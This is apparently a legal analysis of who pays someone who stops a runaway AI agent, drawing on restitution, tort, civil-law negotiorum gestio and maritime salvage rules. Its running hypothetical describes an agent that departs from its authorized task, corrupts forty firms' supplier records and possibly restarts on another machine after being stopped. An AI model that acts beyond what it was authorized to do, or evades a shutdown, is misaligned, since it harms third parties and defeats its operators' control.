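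A defense that works in a lawsuit may not work against a criminal charge. In *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001), the US Supreme Court called it an open question whether federal courts can recognize a necessity defense that Congress has not provided. English courts limit the nearest equivalent, duress of circumstances, to threats of death or serious injury, so an outsider who stopped an AI system over wrong bank details could not rely on it.

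### Repayment for unrequested help

Even if nobody sues the researcher, she has still lost $500. English judges have traditionally been unsympathetic to people who help without being asked and then seek payment. Lord Justice Bowen wrote in *Falcke v. Scottish Imperial Insurance* (1886) that liabilities "are not to be forced upon people behind their backs", though he made an exception for salvage at sea.

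American law is more favorable to them, at least in principle. The Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment, which the American Law Institute published in 2011, deals with emergency help in three sections. Section 20 allows a reasonable charge for professional services needed to protect someone's life or health, as when a doctor treats an unconscious patient. Section 21 covers effective action to protect another person's property or economic interests, if it is reasonable to assume that the owner would want it. Section 22 covers performing someone else's duty, including a duty to the public when health or safety urgently requires it. Courts can decline to follow a restatement because it is not a statute.

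Section 21 fits the researcher best. It sets her payment at the smaller of two sums, the loss she averted and a reasonable charge for her work:

payment = min(*loss averted*, *reasonable charge*) = min($200,000, $500) = $500

Split evenly, that comes to $12.50 from each of the forty firms, and no lawyer would take any of those cases. The operator is a more promising target, because she may have saved it from forty lawsuits. But it could reply that the firms would have lost those lawsuits, so she saved it nothing. Section 21 requires her action to be "effective", so she has no claim under it if the agent restarts on another machine and carries on, however sensible her attempt was. A court might also refuse to help her if she broke the law to get in.

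Countries whose law descends from Roman law are more generous. Roman jurists let anyone who looked after an absent person's affairs uninvited claim expenses. Lawyers still call this kind of help *negotiorum gestio*, or managing another's business. The jurist Ulpian wrote that someone who props up an absent owner's building can claim even if the building later burns down, whereas under section 21 the helper bears the risk of failure.

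Modern codes keep the idea. Under the German Civil Code, the helper must act in the owner's interest and follow the owner's actual or presumed wishes. She must notify the owner as soon as she can and wait for a decision unless delay would be dangerous. If she does all this, the owner has to reimburse her expenses, and German courts generally let professionals charge their usual fee. A helper averting an imminent danger is liable to the owner only for intentional harm or gross negligence. The French Civil Code also makes the owner reimburse useful expenses and compensate the helper for losses she suffered while helping.

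If German law applied, the researcher could bill the operator $500 for her work and would probably owe nothing for the payroll run, unless she had been grossly careless. Neither code entitles her to a reward, though.

### Claims by people who were hurt

Injured rescuers have a more familiar route to payment. In the classic American case, *Wagner v. International Railway Co.* (1921), a man fell from a crowded electric railway car near a bridge because the conductor had left the doors open. His cousin, Arthur Wagner, walked back along the trestle in the dark to look for him and fell too. New York's highest court ordered a new trial of Wagner's claim, and Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that "danger invites rescue." Under the rule in this case, a company whose carelessness endangers one person also wrongs the person who comes to help.

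Someone who broke an arm pulling a pedestrian from under a driverless car could therefore sue the car's operator if the operator had been negligent. Police officers and firefighters often could not, because many states bar them from suing over the ordinary dangers of their work. An unhurt rescuer receives nothing under the doctrine, so it would not help the researcher.

A victim such as Hugging Face can sue the operator for its own losses, but cleanup costs alone may not be enough to support a claim. Intel's staff had spent time trying to block Hamidi's messages, and the California court called it circular to treat the cost of preventing an injury as the injury. Once a victim has proved some other harm, it can usually also recover what it reasonably spent on limiting the damage. Hugging Face is well placed to prove such harm because it had to rebuild machines after a real intrusion. The moderators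 who deleted thousands of wiki pages are not, at least under California's rule, because the wiki kept working.

The victim also has to show that the operator was at fault. California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a standalone defense (Yao, 2026, *Acting with AI*). An operator there could not defend itself merely by saying that nobody told the agent to do what it did. The forty firms would still have to prove negligence, causation and loss, and the operator could still argue that someone else was partly to blame, perhaps the researcher who stopped the agent halfway through a payroll run. If she had used her own AI system to stop the agent, AB 316 would apply to her too.

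It may also be unclear whom to sue. Yao compares an agent that departs from its instructions to an employee who leaves his work to do something of his own. The employer often isn't liable for accidents the employee causes while doing so. When an agent departs from its instructions, some of the responsibility may similarly move from the operator to the developer, through product liability. Yao wants courts to use the agent's logs to determine where it left the task its user had authorized. If an outsider destroys those logs by cutting the power, she may lose the evidence for her own claim.

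Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, proposes removing the need to prove carelessness. American courts already impose strict liability for a few activities, such as blasting with dynamite, that are dangerous even when done carefully. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, argues that advanced AI belongs among them, since its makers themselves say that models are getting better at breaking into computers and that safeguards cannot be perfect. Judges and juries would no longer have to study the latest research to decide what reasonable care requires. He concedes that the argument has a serious weakness, because courts have traditionally reserved this category for risks of physical harm, and most of the damage from AI agents so far has been to data and money.

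But another law professor, Ryan Calo of the University of Washington, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that judges are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence in an industry with few settled standards of care. A new EU product-liability directive, which takes effect in December 2026, will make claims over defective software easier, but only for individuals, so the forty firms could not use it.

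Strict liability would still not give the researcher a tort claim, because the agent did her no harm. Her claim in restitution would still yield only $500, but it would be much harder to resist, because an operator that was certain to owe the firms $200,000 could no longer say that she had saved it nothing.

### How the rules apply to each intervener

| Intervener | Main legal exposure | Best existing route to payment |
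|---|---|---|
| Victim on its own system | Very little, if it goes no further than that | Tort claim against the operator, including reasonable cleanup costs |
| Provider at a chokepoint | Contract claim by a customer it suspended by mistake | Whatever its contract lets it charge the customer |
| Stranger in the operator's system | Prosecution, and suits by the operator and its customers | Reasonable charge in restitution, or expenses under *negotiorum gestio* |
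| Bystander at a physical machine | Claim over a needless or harmful stop | Injury claim under the rescue doctrine |

A bystander who presses a marked stop button faces little legal risk. Perez describes the escalator button as a power conferred on everyone present, and a company that invites the public to press it in an emergency has little ground to complain when someone does. If there is no button, a bystander who pulls cables out of a delivery robot because it is blocking a wheelchair ramp has to rely on the defense of necessity, and may end up paying for the robot.

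A hosting company doesn't need that defense, because it is working on its own servers. It still has more reason to wait than to act quickly, because the forty firms would struggle to show that it owed them any duty to act. Porcaro's proposal would change this more than anything else in current law or the debate about it. He suggests that the hosting provider and the user of the model might be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the whole sum from either. A host that faced a $200,000 bill for waiting until Monday would answer the researcher's call at 2 a.m., but it would probably also suspend many customers whose agents were doing nothing wrong.

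## How does maritime salvage set a reward?

A court will usually award a generous sum to a stranger who saves valuables from a burning ship, but a stranger who carries the same valuables out of a burning house has no right to a reward, however much danger she faced. U.S. Chief Justice John Marshall drew this contrast in an 1804 case. *The Admiralty Law of Salvage* (Robinson, 1938) quotes him to show how far the law of the sea differs from the law on land.

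Most of the modern rules come from the *1989 International Convention on Salvage* (Centre for International Law, 1989). By July 2024, 69 states with more than half of the world's merchant tonnage had ratified it (Berger, *Law of marine salvage*, 2024). The treaty covers ships and other property in danger on the water, so it offers nothing to the researcher who stops the invoice agent. Lawmakers could still borrow its method of setting rewards. It probably already applies to one kind of autonomous machine, crewless cargo ships.

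### Danger, voluntary help and a useful result

A salvor, the person who carries out a salvage, must first show that the property was in danger, though the danger need not be immediate. Courts ask whether a prudent captain would have accepted help on the condition of paying a salvage reward. *Rethinking Environmental Salvage and Salvage Law* (Yu, 2023) describes the case of the *Troilus*, a ship that broke its propeller in the Indian Ocean. One vessel towed it to Aden, and a second towed it on to Britain. The cargo owners argued that the second tow was not salvage because the ship was already safe in Aden. They lost because Aden had no facilities to repair the ship or store the cargo.

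The invoice agent fits this condition awkwardly because it is running smoothly while the supplier records of forty firms are in danger. Salvage law mostly deals with ships that need saving, but the researcher wants to stop an agent that threatens others. This difference is the main reason it is hard to decide who should pay her.

The help must also be voluntary. Article 17 of the Convention rules out payment for work the salvor already owed under a contract made before the danger arose. A tug towing a barge can't claim salvage just because the weather turns bad, unless it does more than its towing contract required. The same would apply to a security company the operator had hired to watch the agent. A hosting company would probably count as a volunteer if its terms allowed but didn't require it to suspend the customer. The usual legal definition also excludes people who act only in their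 own interest. The firm that locks the agent out at 2:15 would therefore earn nothing for protecting its own database, though it might earn something for warning the other thirty-nine.

Finally, the salvor must achieve a useful result, a rule known as "no cure, no pay". Partial success is enough, but Yu explains that a salvor who leaves the ship in as much danger as before gets nothing, however hard the work was. As in restitution, the researcher would go unpaid if the invoice agent restarted on another machine. The main exception is special compensation for work on ships that threaten the environment. It exists because a salvor who prevented a major spill but lost the ship used to get nothing, according to *International Convention on Salvage*, a summary by the IMO, the UN shipping agency.

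A salvor doesn't need a contract, or even the owner's consent, to earn a reward. Lennox-King notes in *Laying the Mark to Port and Starboard* that an owner may have to pay even for a rescue they didn't want. Most professional salvors do sign a contract, usually the standard Lloyd's Open Form, which leaves an arbitrator to set the price afterwards. The rule for cases without a contract is more useful for AI, because an outsider can't sign a contract with an operator who doesn't respond.

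### Ten criteria and a cap

Under Article 13, the court or arbitrator must fix the reward "with a view to encouraging salvage operations" and consider ten listed matters. There is no formula, and the order of the list does not matter. The table's middle column gives the nearest equivalent of each matter for someone who stops an AI agent.

| Criterion at sea | Nearest equivalent for an AI agent | Does it carry over? |
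|---|---|---|
| (a) Salved value of the ship and other property | Worth of the agent and of whatever the stop protected | Often not, because the agent may be worthless |
| (b) Skill and effort in limiting environmental damage | Skill and effort in keeping harm away from outsiders | Only if lawmakers rewrite it |
| (c) Measure of success | How much harm the stop prevented, and for how long | Yes |
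| (d) Nature and degree of the danger | How fast the harm was growing and how hard it was to undo | Yes |
| (e) Skill and effort in saving ship, property and life | Choosing a safe way to stop the agent and preserving its logs | Yes |
| (f) Time, expenses and losses | Staff hours, computing costs, damage to the intervener's systems | Yes |
| (g) Risk of liability and other risks | Lawsuits and prosecution | Only for lawful interventions |
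| (h) Promptness | Time between noticing the problem and stopping it | Yes |
| (i) Availability and use of salvage equipment | Monitoring staff and tools on standby | Yes, for professionals |
| (j) Readiness, efficiency and value of that equipment | Tested tools and working contacts at hosting companies | Yes, for professionals |

The researcher would do well on danger and promptness, since payments sent to wrong bank details are hard to recover and she stopped the agent within minutes. She would do badly on effort and expense, because finding the page and pressing the button took $500 of work. Her best argument for a larger sum is her legal risk, which she valued at $4,000. *The Restitutionary and Economic Analyses of Salvage Law* (Swan, 2009) cites an English case where the judges treated a salvor's liability for pollution as something the award pays for. But that salvor was doing lawful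 work, so legal risk would probably help the researcher's claim only if a legislature first made the stop lawful.

Readiness may be the most useful factor for lawmakers to borrow. Swan notes that courts deliberately pay professional salvors more than ships that happen to be passing, because someone has to pay for tugs that spend most of the year waiting. By the same reasoning, a company that kept staff on watch for runaway agents would earn more than the researcher for pressing the same button.

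The reward can't exceed the value of the property saved (the salved value), even if the criteria would justify more. If a salvor spends $3 million rescuing a ship and cargo worth $2 million, it can receive at most $2 million, plus any interest and legal costs.

The owners of the saved property pay the reward, each in proportion to the value of what they had saved. Suppose a tribunal awards $1 million for saving a ship worth $6 million with cargo worth $4 million. The shipowner owes $600,000 and the cargo owners owe $400,000 between them. A country may instead require one owner to pay the whole sum, and that owner can then recover the others' shares from them.

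The salvor can also enforce the claim against the ship itself, through a maritime lien. Under Article 21, the ship and cargo may not leave the port where they first arrive until their owners put up security, unless the salvor agrees. A salvor can therefore be fairly confident of getting paid, even by an owner on the other side of the world. The researcher has no comparable claim on property. A hosting company could partly fill this gap by refusing to restart a suspended agent until its operator put up security, if its contract allowed that.

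### Why pay more than the work was worth?

Judges have justified salvage rewards in two ways. One is unjust enrichment, the idea that an owner who keeps a ship because of someone else's work should pay for the benefit. The other is that rewards give people an incentive to attempt salvage. In *The Blackwall* (1869), which Robinson quotes, the US Supreme Court described the reward as an inducement to seamen to take on such work, not merely as pay.

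Unjust enrichment explains why the owner pays, why a failed rescue earns nothing and why the reward stops at the salved value. Swan argues that it can't explain the rest. A shipowner benefits equally whether a passing freighter or a professional tug makes the rescue, yet the tug earns more. An award may also exceed the value of the work, which makes sense only if the court is thinking of future rescues.

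For AI, the choice between these justifications would affect how much the researcher could be paid. Unjust enrichment would justify little more than the $500 that American restitution law might already allow her. Lawmakers who wanted to pay her more would have to argue from incentives, and would then need some evidence that the payments lead to rescues.

The best-known version of the incentive argument comes from Landes and Posner, whose 1978 study compares the legal rules of rescue with a competitive market. A ship in distress may have only one tug within reach, and the tug only one possible customer. The tug's crew could demand nearly the whole value of the ship, the ship's captain could play down the danger, and the ship could sink while they haggled. The captain could not have settled the price beforehand, because that would have required contracts with tugs all over the world.

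On their account, salvage law sets roughly the price that competing tugs would have charged. The danger requirement limits the rule to emergencies, when ordinary bargaining is likely to fail. Help must be voluntary, so a ship's crew can't charge extra for doing their own jobs. Payment depends on results, so the owner doesn't need to check how hard the salvor is working. If the captain signs an extortionate contract under pressure, Article 7 of the Convention lets a court change or cancel it.

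Because a salvor collects only on success, the price also has to cover failures. A job that costs $500 and works one time in four must pay $2,000 when it works, or the salvor loses money on average. Swan reports a further result from the model, that the salvor's share of the property should depend on how strongly extra effort improves the chance of rescue. Let *V* be the value of the property, *r* the amount spent on the rescue, *p* the chance that it succeeds and *R* the reward for success. Spending is worthwhile up to the point where another dollar adds one dollar to the expected value saved:

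*V* × d*p*/d*r* = 1

Competition drives the expected reward down to the salvor's cost:

*p* × *R* = *r*

Dividing the reward by the value of the property gives

*R*/*V* = (*r*/*p*) × d*p*/d*r*

The right-hand side is the elasticity of success, the percentage by which the chance of success rises when spending rises by 1 percent. If spending 10 percent more would raise the chance from 50 to 51 percent, a 2 percent increase, the elasticity is 0.2 and the salvor should receive a fifth of the value.

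A reward of the entire value would be far too high. Shipowners would spend too much on avoiding accidents, because a rescue would save them nothing, and salvors would buy too many tugs. The formula gives almost nothing to the researcher at the control page, since extra effort doesn't make the button more likely to work. It gives a larger share to whoever spends money looking for failing agents, if that spending finds more of them.

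No tribunal can observe the elasticity. It sees one successful rescue and has to guess how likely success was. Yu cites a 1986 *Harvard Law Review* note warning that courts may struggle to set the premium that makes up for unsuccessful attempts. Swan objects that Landes and Posner dismiss the reasons judges gave. Those judges wrote about fairness and the public good, and a theory of efficient prices doesn't explain why the public wants professional salvors.

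Some people would also help without payment. In a 1931 American case that Robinson mentions, the owner of a rescued boat argued that local fishermen customarily helped one another for free. The court refused to hear evidence of this custom because it considered it contrary to public policy. Security researchers and volunteer moderators also customarily help for free, and a reward system would pay them for some of that work.

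The model only partly suits AI. Landes and Posner thought that the law doesn't reward rescuers on land because public agencies carry out most rescues there and altruism usually motivates the rest. No public agency seems likely to stop the invoice agent at 2 a.m., so this case is more like rescue at sea. But a shipowner can't know where its ship will get into trouble, whereas an operator knows which servers its agent runs on and can hire someone to watch them. Swan describes a similar arrangement in Auckland, where yacht owners who join the coastguard get free tows. The argument for setting a reward afterwards is therefore weak between an operator and its rescuer, who could often have made a contract beforehand. It is much stronger for the forty firms, because they couldn't have known which agents would damage their records.

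Rescuers are also closer at hand online. A ship may have one tug within a day's sailing, but hundreds of people could open an unprotected control page within an hour of hearing about a reward. The Convention divides a reward among several salvors according to what each contributed. Splitting the reward this way would limit the operator's bill, but it wouldn't prevent five strangers from changing the same settings at once.

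### When the thing stopped is the danger

The cap at salved value is the hardest rule to transfer. Suppose the invoice agent and the rest of the operator's software are worth $3,000. If those are the property saved, the researcher's reward can't exceed $3,000, even though she prevented $200,000 of damage. A $3,000 reward wouldn't cover the $4,500 she stands to lose in work and legal risk.

The reward could instead reflect the lawsuits she spared the operator. Maritime lawyers call this liability salvage, and an English judge came close to accepting it in *The Whippingham* (1934). Salvors had taken control of a vessel and kept it from colliding with others. The judge held that saving a vessel from doing damage that might lead to claims was itself a service, partly because even a successful defence costs money. This resembles stopping a harmful AI agent. But Yu regards the decision as exceptional.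 Under the prevailing view, avoiding liability can increase a reward for saving property but can't earn one alone. During the drafting of the 1989 treaty, the law professor Erling Selvig proposed recognizing liability salvage in a report, but the drafters abandoned the idea.

Swan gives a major objection to it: nobody can measure a liability that never arose. This objection is weaker for AI agents, but still applies. The agent's logs might show that it had reached twelve firms and was working through a list of forty at a steady rate, but not how many of the remaining twenty-eight would have noticed the wrong bank details on Monday before paying anyone.

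The people whose property was in danger could also pay. In *Merritt & Chapman v. United States* (1927), the US Supreme Court held that a salvage company could claim for helping to save the liner *Leviathan*, although its crews had fought a fire on nearby piers and not on the ship. The forty firms are in a similar position to the liner's owner. If a tribunal treated the $200,000 as the value saved and awarded a tenth of it, the researcher would receive $20,000, or $500 from each firm. Unlike the operator's $3,000, that would comfortably cover her costs and legal risk.

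Each victim would pay $500 to avoid losing $5,000 and could try to recover the money from the operator, though charging victims may still seem unfair. If the law used the Convention's option of making one party pay first, and named the operator, the researcher would have to collect from one party instead of forty. But the *Leviathan* was a ship, and salvage law doesn't make every beneficiary pay. Swan notes that a salvor who keeps oil off a beach has no claim against the beach's owners. Anyone designing an AI scheme would have to decide whether a firm's supplier records are more like the liner or the beach.

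### Refusals, mistakes and lives

Under Article 19, a salvor earns nothing for work done despite an "express and reasonable prohibition" from the owner or captain. An automatic email promising a reply on Monday is not a prohibition. If the operator wakes up at 2:30 and writes, "Leave it alone, we are looking into it," that refusal looks much less reasonable than a shipowner's refusal of a tow, because the shipowner often risks mainly its own ship and its customers' cargo, while the operator risks the records of forty strangers. The exception is when the operator really is about to stop the agent and knows that the button would wreck the payroll run.

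Article 19 also lets the owners of endangered property that was never on board the ship refuse help. By analogy, each of the forty firms could refuse the researcher's help with its own records, which would be sensible for any firm that was already restoring them. When pollution threatens the coast, the coastal state can overrule a bad refusal because the Convention preserves its right to give directions, but the researcher has no comparable authority to ask at that hour.

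The Convention doesn't give salvors immunity either. Article 8 requires them to take due care, a stricter standard than avoiding gross negligence. In *The Tojo Maru* (1972), a salvage company's diver fired a bolt into the side of a tanker that still contained explosive gas, and the explosion badly damaged the ship. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the company liable for its diver's negligence even though it had saved the ship. On the same principle, if the researcher earned $20,000 but carelessly caused $20,000 of damage to the payroll run, she would end up with nothing. Under Article 18, a salvor who helped cause the emergency or acted dishonestly can also lose some or all of the payment.

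Some of the duties in Article 8 would transfer well to AI systems. A salvor must call in other salvors when the circumstances require it and let them take part when the owner reasonably asks. The owner must cooperate and take the ship back once it is safe. A researcher who stopped an agent would have to hand control to the operator's engineers when they arrived, and the operator could not leave her looking after it for a week.

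Salvage law's treatment of people who save only lives would transfer badly to AI failures. In *The Zephyrus* (1842), rescuers saved a ship's crew but not the ship, and the court gave them nothing. Later American decisions followed the same rule. Robinson considered it unjust, since a storm that makes cargo impossible to save may also be the most dangerous for rescuers. Britain modified the rule by statute in 1854. Under Article 16 of the Convention, the people saved still owe nothing, but someone who saves lives can claim a fair share of the payment to another salvor who saves property or limits environmental damage in the same accident. If no other salvor does so, there is usually no payment to share.

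Article 10 partly makes up for this by requiring every captain to help anyone in danger of being lost at sea, if the captain can do so without serious danger to the ship and those aboard. A stranger who notices a hospital's AI agent changing drug doses will often have no such duty. Under rules copied from the Convention, she would earn a reward for stopping the agent from deleting the hospital's billing software but nothing for saving the patients. A scheme for AI would need another way to set rewards in such cases, such as a fixed payment from a public fund.

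### Ships without crews

Courts have not always extended salvage law to new kinds of machines. Robinson describes a case from the 1930s in which an American aviator, Hutchinson, tried to cross the Atlantic by seaplane with his family and crew. The plane came down at sea and sank, and the crew of an English trawler rescued the party and some valuable equipment. A British court dismissed the salvage claim because a seaplane was not a vessel. Robinson calls the decision ungracious, and two international aviation agreements had adopted the opposite position.

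A cargo ship that sails itself should count as a vessel under the 1989 Salvage Convention, which defines one as "any ship or craft, or any structure capable of navigation", without mentioning a crew. It is harder to say whether the reward criteria in Article 13 still make sense for such ships. Suri, in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ship (MASS) and the Salvage Convention 1989*, argues that crewless ships need distinct treatment. If they greatly reduce the likelihood and the risks of accidents, those criteria will need to be reconsidered, and the policies behind the whole treaty may too.

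Salvage awards may need to grow as accidents become rarer, because they pay for tugs that wait months for a job. If a company's ten rescues a year fell to two, each award would have to contribute five times as much to keep the same tugs waiting. Otherwise shipowners or governments would have to pay for the tugs another way, perhaps with an annual fee.

Salvors of a crewless ship have no lives to save on board, but they also have nobody to catch a towline or explain what has failed. There may be no captain to accept or refuse help, so the decision would fall to the owner or to someone in a control room ashore, who may have lost contact with the ship. The danger test is also harder to apply. Engineers can program a crewless ship to stop and hold its position when it loses contact, and the crew of a passing tug might think it was abandoned. If they towed it to port, they could interrupt a safety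 procedure and then claim payment from the owner.

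## How is a salvor paid for preventing pollution?

An ordinary salvage reward can't exceed the value of the property saved, so salvors have little reason to help an old tanker that is worth far less than the damage its oil could do. *Adequacy of Federal Marine Salvage Policy in the United States* (Hess, 2013) shows that a salvor with an 80 percent chance of success needs a reward of 125 percent of its costs to break even. For a job that costs $4 million, that is $5 million. If the ship and cargo are worth $2 million, no court can award that much, so a company that has to make money won't take the job.

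The people on the coast may have far more at stake. Spain refused shelter to the damaged tanker *Prestige* in 2002. Yu quotes a later estimate by the president of the International Salvage Union, the salvors' trade association, that a rescue would have cost about $10 million and a local clean-up another $30 million. Yu also cites a study that estimated Galicia's indirect losses at about €2.3 billion in 2003 alone. The president had an interest in making salvage look cheap, but even if his figures were ten times too low, salvage would have cost far less than those losses.

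### What the *Amoco Cadiz* changed

On March 16, 1978, the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany after its steering failed, and its oil damaged more than 200 miles of French coast. According to *Environmental Salvage* (de la Rue and Anderson, 2012), no other ship has put so much oil ashore. Critics accused the salvors of delaying while the parties haggled over terms. A court in Chicago rejected the accusation six years later, but by then governments had lost confidence in a system that relied on private companies to protect their coasts. Within months of the wreck, the UN shipping agency was considering a new salvage treaty, state-sponsored salvage and wider powers for coastal states.

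A tug was on the scene of the *Amoco Cadiz*, but governments feared that next time there might be none. They were partly to blame for that risk. In October 1978 Britain refused to let the damaged tanker *Christos Bitas* into port, and it was scuttled in the Atlantic. The next year, authorities in the Caribbean made salvors tow the *Atlantic Empress* 300 miles out to sea, where it exploded and sank. Bishop, who argues the salvors' case in *The Development of Environmental Salvage and Review of the Salvage Convention 1989*, writes that they could not recover even their expenses from such jobs. De la Rue and Anderson, one of whom worked for a shipowners' insurer, say that the salvors lost no money in either case, and mention a voluntary payment for keeping oil off the coast. The reforms seem to have come more from fear that salvors would refuse future jobs than from past refusals.

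In 1979 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market behind the standard salvage contract, set up a working party that proposed a "pollution fund" for laden tankers. The scheme would have valued the pollution claims that a salvor had spared the shipowner and paid the salvor out of that sum, even if no property survived. This was liability salvage, the idea that drafters of the 1989 treaty also abandoned.

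The P&I clubs, the mutual insurers that cover shipowners' liabilities to other people, would have paid the bill. They objected that nobody could calculate the fund. An arbitrator would have to guess how much oil would have escaped, what it would have damaged, whether the owner would have been liable and whether a legal limit would have capped the claims. The clubs preferred a more predictable bill, so they offered instead to pay a salvor's expenses even if the rescue failed. Lloyd's accepted this "safety net" in 1980 for tankers carrying oil, and allowed salvors up to 15 percent on top of their expenses.

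### Expenses plus an increase

The 1989 Salvage Convention extended the safety-net payment to all kinds of ships. Article 14 (in the text published by the Centre for International Law) calls this payment "special compensation". To qualify, a salvor must have worked on a ship that threatened environmental damage, either by itself or through its cargo, but doesn't need to have prevented the damage.

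The tribunal starts with the salvor's expenses, which are its out-of-pocket costs plus a "fair rate" for the equipment and staff it reasonably used. If the salvor prevented or reduced environmental damage, the tribunal can add up to 30 percent. If it considers a larger increase fair and just, it can go up to 100 percent. It then subtracts whatever ordinary reward the salvor can claim under Article 13, and the shipowner alone owes the difference. With *E* for the expenses, *u* for the increase and *R* for the ordinary reward, the sum due is

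special compensation = max(0, (1 + *u*) × *E* − *R*)

Suppose the salvor's expenses are $4 million and the ship and cargo are worth $2 million, so the ordinary reward can't exceed $2 million. If the salvor prevents a spill and the tribunal adds 30 percent to the expenses, the total is $5.2 million. The shipowner then owes $3.2 million on top of a full $2 million reward. The table shows how the payment changes with the outcome.

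| Outcome | Ordinary reward | Expenses plus increase | Special compensation due | Salvor's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spill prevented, $2 million of property saved | $2 million | $5.2 million | $3.2 million | $5.2 million |
| Spill prevented, no property saved | $0 | $5.2 million | $5.2 million | $5.2 million |
| Spill not prevented, $2 million of property saved | $2 million | $4 million | $2 million | $4 million |
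| Spill not prevented, no property saved | $0 | $4 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| Spill prevented, valuable ship earns a $9 million reward | $9 million | $5.2 million | $0 | $9 million |

In the first two rows, the salvor earns the same whether or not it saves the property, so preventing the spill is its only financial reason to do extra work. A salvor whose negligence let the pollution happen can lose some or all of the compensation.

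The double limit of 30 and 100 percent was a compromise. Bishop recounts that some delegates at the treaty conference would accept no more than 30 percent while others insisted on 100, and the dispute nearly ruined ten years of work. The delegates wrote both numbers into the text and left courts to make sense of them. Arbitrators have treated 30 percent as a limit to exceed only in the most serious cases. The highest increase Bishop knew of was 65 percent. He thought 100 percent very unlikely because an arbitrator can always imagine a worse disaster and would save the maximum for that.

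### Proving that a spill would have happened

Lloyd's arbitrators require much less proof for the expenses than for the increase. A reasonable belief that the ship threatened the environment is enough for the expenses, but to earn the increase, the salvor must show that substantial damage would probably have occurred without its work.

Bishop describes a small ship that ran aground on rocks in northern Scotland and leaked about 30 tonnes of gas oil. Salvors removed the other 45 tonnes but lost the ship. The appeal arbitrator awarded their expenses but no increase, because the first 30 tonnes had done no harm to the environment and he was not satisfied that the remaining 45 would have.

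The *Castor* was carrying about 30,000 tons of gasoline when salvors kept it from grounding on the Spanish coast, after six countries had refused it shelter. The arbitrator again found enough of a threat to justify paying expenses. He accepted that a grounding might have killed some birds and fish, but saw no evidence that it would have significantly depleted their populations. The damage would not have been "substantial", so the salvors got no increase.

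These salvors had to decide what to do before anyone could know how bad the spill would be. If they had been paid only for proven benefits, they would have borne the whole cost of any sensible precaution that couldn't be shown to have helped. Paying their expenses when they reasonably believed there was a threat avoids that, but shipowners' insurers complained that arbitrators found a threat too easily, even where the risk of pollution was low.

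### The *Nagasaki Spirit* and the price of a tug

A dispute over the phrase "fair rate" reached Britain's highest court. On September 19, 1992, the tanker *Nagasaki Spirit* collided with the container ship *Ocean Blessing* in the Malacca Strait. *Semco Salvage & Marine Pte Ltd v Lancer Navigation Co Ltd*, in Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter, reports that about 12,000 tonnes of oil escaped and caught fire, that only two of the tanker's crew survived, and that everyone aboard the *Ocean Blessing* died. Malaysian police, worried about pollution, ordered the salvage company, Semco, to tow the tanker away from their coast. According to the CMI Database, the tanker then lay at anchor off Indonesia for three weeks, and Semco returned it to its owners in Singapore in December.

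Semco's tug *Salvenus* cost an average of $1,990 a day to keep over a year. The arbitrator assumed that such a tug works only half the time, which made the cost $3,980 per working day. An ordinary commercial tow would have earned about $7,000 a day. The arbitrator allowed $16,000 a day because he thought salvors who only recovered their costs would have no reason to stay in business. With a 65 percent increase, his total was 12.6 million Singapore dollars, 3.1 million more than the ordinary reward. An appeal arbitrator cut the tug's rate by more than half and raised the ordinary reward, so no special compensation was due.

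The House of Lords, in *Semco Salvage v. Lancer Navigation Co* (1997), agreed that a fair rate excludes profit. Lord Mustill pointed out that people "incur" expenses, not profits. He also thought salvors no longer needed a profit on failed jobs, because the treaty let them recover their costs if they failed and profit from the increase if they succeeded.

The rate includes a share of the cost of keeping tugs idle. Faure and Yu (2023) therefore go too far in *Is Environmental Salvage an Oxymoron?* when they accuse the judges of completely neglecting salvors' need for profits to pay for expensive equipment they seldom use. But a company that can only break even on its failures has to earn all its profit from its successes, and Article 14 applies mainly to jobs where the property is worth little and the environmental benefit is hard to prove.

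The ruling also left tribunals with a great deal of accounting. Lord Mustill expected them to make fairly rough estimates, but Bishop describes arbitrators working through a company's entire accounts to apportion its overheads and the idle time of each tug. Salvors could wait years to learn how much they would be paid. They also had no claim on the ship for special compensation, so some insurers refused to put up security and then settled for much less than the arbitrator had awarded.

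### A price list instead of an audit

In 1999 the salvors, the P&I clubs and the property insurers agreed on a replacement, the Special Compensation P&I Club Clause, or SCOPIC. It is an optional addition to the Lloyd's contract, so it doesn't help a salvor who has no contract. *SCOPIC 2020* (Lloyd's, 2020) lets the salvor invoke the clause at any time by writing to the shipowner, whether or not the environment is threatened. From then on, the salvor earns fixed rates for its staff, tugs and equipment, plus its out-of-pocket expenses and a standard bonus of 25 percent. If the rates and expenses come to $4 million, the bonus brings the total to $5 million, and the shipowner owes whatever part of that exceeds the ordinary reward.

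Under this arrangement, nobody has to prove what environmental damage would have occurred without the salvor's work. A committee with three members each from the clubs, the salvors, the property insurers and the shipowners reviews the rates every three years, according to Lloyd's *Appendix B (SCOPIC)* (2020). The shipowner must provide $3 million in security within two working days. If it doesn't, the salvor can withdraw from the clause and go back to Article 14.

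Because salvors earn more the longer they work, the owner needs some control over the bill. It can send a representative to watch the operation, and it can stop the payments with at least five days' notice. Salvors also pay a penalty if they invoke the clause when they don't need it. Suppose a salvor invokes it and then earns an ordinary reward of $10 million, when SCOPIC would have paid $6 million if it had applied from the first day. The salvor loses a quarter of the $4 million difference, so its reward falls to $9 million. A salvor who expects to save a valuable ship therefore has a reason not to invoke SCOPIC.

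The rates pay salvors more than Article 14 does under the House of Lords' reading. The insurer Steamship Mutual (1999) called them "profitable" for salvors in a circular to its shipowner members. De la Rue and Anderson expected the SCOPIC bill for the container ship *Rena*, which grounded on a reef off New Zealand in 2011, to reach about $95 million, then a record. But a salvor gets the same 25 percent however much damage it prevents.

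### The salvors' failed bid for more

In 2012, the International Salvage Union, which represents salvors, proposed replacing special compensation with an environmental award on top of the ordinary reward in its *Position Paper on the 1989 Salvage Convention*. A tribunal would set the amount, taking into account how much damage the salvor had prevented and how much that had benefited others. The award would be larger if a spill would have made the shipowner liable. The shipowner would pay it, up to a cap that depended on the ship's size, though the paper left the figures blank.

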